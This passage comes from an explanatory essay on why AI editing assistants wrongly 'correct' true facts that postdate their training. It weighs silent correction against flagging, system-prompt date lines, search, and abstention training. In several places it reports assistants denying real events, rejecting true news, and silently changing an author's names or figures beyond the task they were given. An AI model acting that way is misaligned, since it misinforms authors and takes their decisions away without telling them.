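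A shop with 100,000 product descriptions might face thousands of flags, which nobody would read carefully. But a batch that large also makes it possible to measure p. Staff could check a random sample of 200 proposed corrections and let the assistant make the rest without flagging them only if nearly all of the sample were right. They would have to check each kind of correction separately, since the assistant could be right on average but often wrong about dates.

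ClueBot NG is a program that automatically undoes Wikipedia edits it judges to be vandalism. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, volunteers tightened its setting to cut its false-positive rate from 0.25% to a maximum of 0.1%, accepting that it would catch about 40% of vandalism instead of 55%.

That choice implies a high D. Suppose 5% of edits are vandalism. Out of 10,000 edits, the bot would wrongly undo about 14 fewer good edits with the stricter setting, but miss 75 more acts of vandalism. To prefer that setting, the volunteers would have to regard undoing a good edit as more than five times as bad as missing a bad one. About 95% of the bot's reverts would be right at that setting.

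A newer tool, Automoderator, has a similarly strict setting. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Define Automoderator's default configuration for small wikis* proposes a "cautious" threshold score of 0.985. In 2026 the developers added a mode that logs edits instead of reverting them, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Allow communities to configure Automoderator's log-only mode via Community Configuration*. Wikipedia keeps every old version of a page, so anyone can see a revert and undo it. Changes that leave no such record should meet a stricter standard.

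Silent correction may also be better when nobody will read the flags, for example when a program passes the assistant's text straight to a website. The choice is then between correcting silently and leaving the text alone. With D = 1, Chow's rule favours correcting above a threshold of 0.5. But if nobody reads the flags, probably nobody will catch wrong corrections either, so D should be higher. With D = 3, the threshold is 0.75.

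### Flagging an error that is certain

When p is 1, silent correction scores 0.12 higher than a flag. Authors who wrongly dismiss a correct flag account for 0.10 of the difference, and the penalty for reading the flag accounts for the other 0.02. These scores measure only whether the statement ends up true, and an author may care about other things too.

The author will have to defend the report and may repeat its contents elsewhere. Suppose the report gives the cost of a dam as 41 million when the right figure is 14 million, and the assistant silently corrects it. The author still believes the figure is 41 million and may use it at a press conference the next day. If the mistake came from a bad spreadsheet that also supplied six other numbers, a flag would have given the author a reason to check them.

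One way to include the author's wishes is to subtract a penalty for changing the text without permission. With the example values, a penalty above 0.12 makes the flag better even at p = 1. But a large enough B still always justifies a silent change, which is odd, because the author most needs to hear about the most important errors.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes a framework in which an assistant can stay silent, ask, offer a suggestion or act, and scores each option by its benefits minus drawbacks such as interruption and mistakes. The framework makes permission a separate requirement, because a large enough benefit could outweigh a lack of permission if it were scored as just another drawback. An editing assistant that followed this principle would first rule out every change the writer hadn't authorised, then choose the best remaining option.

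This seems right for factual claims, and it doesn't rule out silent correction. An author who asks an assistant to fix every wrong date without reporting the changes has given permission, and the choice can then be based on the scores. "Tidy this up" gives permission to fix the commas, but is hard to read as permission to change the name of the water agency's director.

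## What reduces wrong corrections?

The easiest remedy is for a developer to add a few lines to the system prompt giving the model today's date, its knowledge cutoff and some instructions about events after the cutoff. Remedies that take more work include making the assistant look things up and training it to object less readily.

### The date and the cutoff

The November 9 system prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) puts the model's reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of May 2026. Claude should answer as a well-informed person from May would if talking to someone from today. When asked who currently holds an office, it should name the last person it knew to hold the office, warn that this may be outdated and point the user to web search. More generally, it "neither confirms nor denies post-May 2026 claims it can't verify without search". An assistant that followed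 this rule would not have answered "That didn't happen" about Maduro's capture.

However, the rule can fail when a statement has no date. The sentence about Helen Marsh contains no year, so a model may not recognise it as a claim about November, because it looks the same as a mistake about May. The line on office holders should cover her case, but Anthropic gives no similar line for a renamed product or a new safety limit.

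Even a model that always followed an instruction to leave statements newer than its cutoff alone would make many wrong corrections. In the earlier calculation with invented rates, a model checking 10,000 statements fixed 50 errors and made 386 true statements false. Of those 386, 198 were newer than its cutoff. If the model left all 198 alone, it would still make the other 188 false, and its precision would rise from about 11% to 21%.

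When a general rule isn't enough, a developer can state the individual fact in the prompt. Anthropic included a notice in the Opus 5 prompt about US export controls that led it to suspend two other models on June 12, 2026 and restore them on July 1. The notice includes an explanation that these events came after Claude's training data and an instruction to confirm the suspension. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic had to state who the US president was in an earlier prompt, for Claude Opus 4.6, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which had a later training cutoff. This method suits a few facts that millions of people ask about, but developers won't add obscure ones, such as who directs a water agency.

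Phan and Nguyen found, using questions about Vietnamese provinces, that a date works better at the start of a question than in the system prompt. A report's author can therefore start the request with today's date and a line such as "this report covers events since October".

Developers also have to give the model the right dates. dmarkin reported on OpenAI's forum, in *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, that GPT-5.4's built-in prompt gave its cutoff as June 2024, while OpenAI's documentation gives August 31, 2025. GPT-5.4 declined to "state reliably" any facts from after June 2024, although another user got news from it up to June 2025 without a search.

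Relying on a cutoff date that is 14 months too early makes a model too willing to accept new names. For an office that changes hands every four years on average, GPT-5.4 should have put the chance of a change since its cutoff at about 14% at the end of March 2026, but the wrong date would imply 35%. The mistake would prevent some wrong corrections, but the model would also miss errors that it knew enough to catch.

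Google's sample instructions for Gemini 3 Flash include the line "Remember it is 2026 this year," as reproduced in Tabbit's *Google official structured prompting agent workflow*. A developer who pastes the line unchanged will be giving the model the wrong year from January 1, 2027. Tabbit advises having the application fill in the year.

An author can't easily find out which instructions an assistant has. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes only one version of each current model's system prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Its prompt updates don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software, so those companies have to write their own date instructions. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed Anthropic and xAI as publishing system prompts, and OpenAI,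 Google DeepMind and Meta as not publishing them. Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer without supplying it, so OpenAI apparently adds the date itself.

### Why an assistant with search may not use it

A search would confirm Marsh's appointment in seconds, but chat products don't search for every request because searching uses computing power and slows the reply. According to CJR, automated routing systems use signals from the prompt and its context to decide whether a search is worthwhile. The companies don't disclose how these systems work, and the methods probably change constantly.

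The routing can go wrong because the system treats stored knowledge as good enough. Perplexity's denial of Maduro's capture had a different cause. A spokesperson told *Wired* that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", and CJR takes this to mean that the model used less computing power on it and may have relied on old data. If so, the system checked a true claim less thoroughly because it sounded unlikely.

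A model is probably even less likely to search when it is editing. "Tidy this up", followed by four pages of text, contains no question, let alone one plainly about the present like "Who runs the national water agency?", and the sentence about Marsh is one of hundreds. If the model has high confidence about Brandt, it also has little reason to look him up.

One way to reduce wrong corrections is to require a search however confident the model is. A text posted by a user on Diffchecker, *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, contains such a rule for Claude. The rule requires a search before any factual answer about the present-day world, including who holds a role and what something costs, and includes the line "Claude's confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search". Anthropic has not published this text, so it may not be accurate. It is consistent with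 a conversation in which Claude described search guidelines to Willison as one of several blocks added after the published prompt.

Checking every statement in a long report this way would be slow. It would be faster to search only for the statements the assistant is about to change. In the first example, the assistant changed 8 of the report's 200 statements, 3 rightly and 5 wrongly. Suppose again that a search supports 90% of right corrections and 5% of wrong ones, and that the assistant drops any change without support. On average it would keep 2.7 right corrections and 0.25 wrong ones. Precision would rise from 37.5% to about 92%, and recall would fall from 75% to about 68%. The gain in precision seems well worth the lost recall and the eight searches.

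CJR blames the companies when chatbots fail to search. *Wired* had called the false denials expected behaviour and advised users to remember that chatbots may be stuck in the past. CJR replies that users can't see or control the routing, and that a company that advertises live search has sold a defective product if its chatbot doesn't search when asked a simple question about current events. This seems right, but until the products improve, an author should explicitly ask for a search and check that the assistant's objections link to pages.

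### Old pages and distrusted pages

People wrote about Brandt for years, so a search for the agency's director may return nine pages that name him and one that names his successor, Marsh. An assistant that counted pages would pick the wrong name, so it should compare the pages' dates instead. A page from March that names Brandt doesn't contradict one from November that names Marsh, because the agency could have changed directors in between.

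The assistant also has to use the right year in its searches. In the snippets that Tabbit copies, Google tells Gemini to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries, presumably because the model would otherwise add an old year and get old pages. Search doesn't fully solve the problem, since it led three of the four models in Kai and colleagues' study to make more needless edits.

A model may also find the right page and reject it as false, as Gemini 3 Pro did with news from 2026. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* acknowledges a related problem. When a prompt contradicts real-world facts, the model "may revert to its training data rather than your prompt". The guide's example is a prompt that describes crabs as fictional. It recommends stating that the supplied text is the only source of truth for the session.

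That instruction would probably protect Marsh's name, but it also prevents most fact-checking, because a model that must treat everything outside the report as untrue has no basis for objecting to a wrong date in it. Models also vary in how well they obey such an instruction, as Zahraei and colleagues found with a similar one.

Two of Google's other tips are useful for editing, though the guide gives no test results for them. The first is to avoid broad bans such as "do not infer", which can stop the model from doing basic arithmetic. An author who wants impossible percentages caught can instead ask for calculations based strictly on the text. The second is to put restrictions at the end of a complex prompt, because the model may ignore them if they come too early. An instruction such as "do not change any names, dates or figures" would therefore go after the report.

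Google also suggests splitting a request in two, so that the model first checks whether it has the information and stops if it doesn't. This may help with obscure places, one of the cases Google has in mind. It is less promising for facts that have changed if the model checks from memory, because it would find plenty of support for Brandt.

### Listing edits before making them

An assistant can correct the language of a text, leave every factual claim as written, and return a list of the claims it doubts. Each entry gives the original sentence, the proposed replacement, the reason, and a source with its date. The author decides which replacements to accept, and a simple program inserts them.

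The source is the most useful part of an entry, because a model can give convincing reasons for a wrong objection, as Gemini 3 did with Karpathy's pictures. An author who reads "from memory, no source found" next to Brandt's name knows how seriously to take the objection.

Separating factual corrections from style edits also makes "accept all" much less dangerous, because the author can accept the style edits together and take a minute to check each disputed fact. Planning the edits first probably helps too, since Kai and colleagues credited a to-do list with reducing their agents' needless edits.

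A model may leave a change off its own list, so the author needs a check that doesn't depend on the model. A short program could compare every name, number and date in the original and new versions and report the differences. It would report "Brandt" however fluent the new sentence was. It would also report harmless changes, such as "14m" for "14 million", and it would miss a "may" that became an "is" or a claim the assistant reversed without changing a name, number or date.

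Coding tools make this kind of review easier than most writing tools do. Programmers normally keep every version of a file and read changes as a diff, a display of only the lines that differ. Willison applied this method to prose by having Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, turn Anthropic's published prompts into a version history. He then read the diff between two of the prompts. Diffs make changes like Gemini Code Assist's replacements easy to see and undo, though a diff didn't save Luiz_Gabriel_dos_San's project from them.

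Chatbots usually respond to pasted text with a new version that doesn't mark the changes. OpenAI used to offer canvas, a separate editing window, in its main models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, canvas stopped being available in GPT-5.5 in May 2026, and ChatGPT now puts writing in blocks within its replies. An author can find the changes by comparing the block with the original in a word processor.

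OpenAI also introduced a plan that GPT-5.4 Thinking can show before it answers, so that the user can redirect it partway through. This helps if the plan includes "update outdated names". It doesn't help when the model writes "Tomas" by mistake halfway through a sentence, because the plan wouldn't include that change.

### Training models to hold back

Models often guess because training rewards guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, so guessing is better than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and recommend that tests penalise confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty.

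A model that declines to answer more often can give far fewer wrong answers and nearly as many right ones. In OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The models differ in other ways too, so declining more often may not explain the whole drop in wrong answers.

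Wrong corrections are harder to reduce when facts have changed, because the model doesn't detect the gap in its knowledge as it might with obscure trivia. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline questions they can't reliably answer, including questions affected by outdated information. In its tests, larger models were hardly better at declining such questions, and training models to reason made them worse by 24% on average. A carefully written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

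An assistant that holds back more also misses more errors. Take the assistant that checks 10,000 statements, fixes 50 errors and makes 198 wrong corrections. Suppose training makes it drop 90% of the wrong corrections but also 40% of the right ones. It then fixes 30 errors and makes about 20 wrong corrections. Precision rises from 20% to 60%, while recall falls from 50% to 30%. Most authors would accept that, but the gain in precision depends on the model dropping a far larger share of its wrong corrections than of its right ones. If it dropped 90% of both, precision would stay at 20%.

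With prompts alone, the small models tested by Moon and by Zhang and Beheshti mostly failed to do this, while GPT-5 did much better in the study by Myles and colleagues. Training might help most if developers could use the internal signal of changed facts that Elbadry and colleagues found. Nobody seems to have tried this on document editing.

A developer can also rule out answers from memory for a whole category of facts. Anthropic's Opus 5 prompt does this for over-the-counter children's medicines, when the user mentions a child and isn't a health professional asking for work. Claude should look up the product's label. If it can't find one, it should not give a number from memory and should refer the user to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. The rule applies however sure the model is. An editing assistant could use a similar rule for office holders, prices, version numbers and official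 statistics.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) partly addresses wrong corrections. It tells Claude to flag any specific figure, name or fact that it gives but can't verify, and to admit that it doesn't know when it has no real basis for one. But the model's training on Brandt gives it some basis, so this rule would help more with obscure facts than with outdated ones.

### What editors and developers prescribe

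Human editors solved much of this problem with a rule. Under the Australian Government Style Manual, a proofreader who doubts a fact raises a query and leaves the content alone. The rule doesn't require the editor to be well calibrated, because an editor who is certain of an error and one who has a vague doubt both write the same kind of note, and the author answers it.

OpenAI's principles lead to a similar result, but less directly. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) recommends limiting the effect of a model's errors by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own decisions. According to OpenAI, an update that September added two principles for agents, which are that an assistant should act only within an agreed scope, like a consultant with a contract, and that it should disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones.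 OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also compares the ideal model to a "high-integrity human assistant" who helps people make their own best decisions.

These principles count against silently changing Marsh's name in the water agency's report. The change is outside the agreed scope, it is a side effect the author isn't told about, and it takes a decision away from the author. But the principles are general, so an assistant has to work out that replacing one word in a sentence it was already rewriting is a side effect. OpenAI's more specific rule for transforming text is closer to the editors' rule, but its example involves a real bug, and it doesn't cover cases where the model is wrong about there being an error.

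OpenAI updated the Spec again in August 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The change could increase wrong corrections if a model treats every unfamiliar fact as a false premise. ChatGPT and Perplexity made roughly this mistake about Maduro's capture.

Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave, relies more on professional judgment. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should stay within the scope of its task, be honest about what it did and how confident it is, and point out apparent mistakes while respecting the other person's final decision. A good copyeditor would recognise these standards. The constitution has no set procedure, such as always leaving the original wording in place, for handling a disputed fact in a user's document.

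Some of Anthropic's instructions for chat may make it harder for Claude to write good queries. The Opus 5 prompt asks Claude to keep caveats brief, to avoid asking more than one question per reply, and generally not to quote or paraphrase the user's messages unless asked, because this can seem rude. These rules are sensible for conversation, but a copyeditor may have six queries about a report and has to quote a sentence in each. OpenAI has similar reasons to keep replies smooth, and in March 2026 it promoted GPT-5.3 Instant as having fewer unnecessary caveats. An author who wants queries should therefore ask for a complete list.

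Written rules also don't guarantee behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that measure how well models follow it. It would help to add a test in which the user asks the model to tidy a document containing a true but unfamiliar fact, since a model could pass a test with only false facts by correcting everything it doubts.

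### Which remedy suits which cause

| Remedy | Recent events | Niche facts | Local figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and cutoff in the prompt | Helps, especially in the request itself | No help | Helps only if the figure is new |
| Search | Helps most, if the assistant compares the pages' dates | Helps if the fact is online | Helps if the page uses the same definition |
| Training to hold back | Limited help, because confidence stays high | Helps, because models are less confident about obscure subjects | Unclear |
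| A list of queries | Helps, because the author usually knows the news | Helps if the author has a source | Helps if the query gives the definition and year |

For recent events, an author can get most of the benefit by putting the date in the request and telling the assistant to search before it disputes anything. In the Marsh example, finding the agency's own announcement would settle the question.

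Holding back corrections is more useful for niche facts. If the year a village built its water tower appears only in a parish archive, a search will find nothing, and the assistant should treat that as a reason to leave the author's date alone. Even a crude rule works well for such facts, because the author is usually the better source.

Searching is least likely to prevent a wrong correction when the figure is local. A search for the agency's leakage rate may find the international database's 22%, which seems to support changing the report's 14%. The two numbers may both be right if the sources define leakage differently, so the assistant needs to look up each definition as well as each number. It should also ask the author whether the 14% includes water that customers use without paying, which the author can probably answer in a few seconds.
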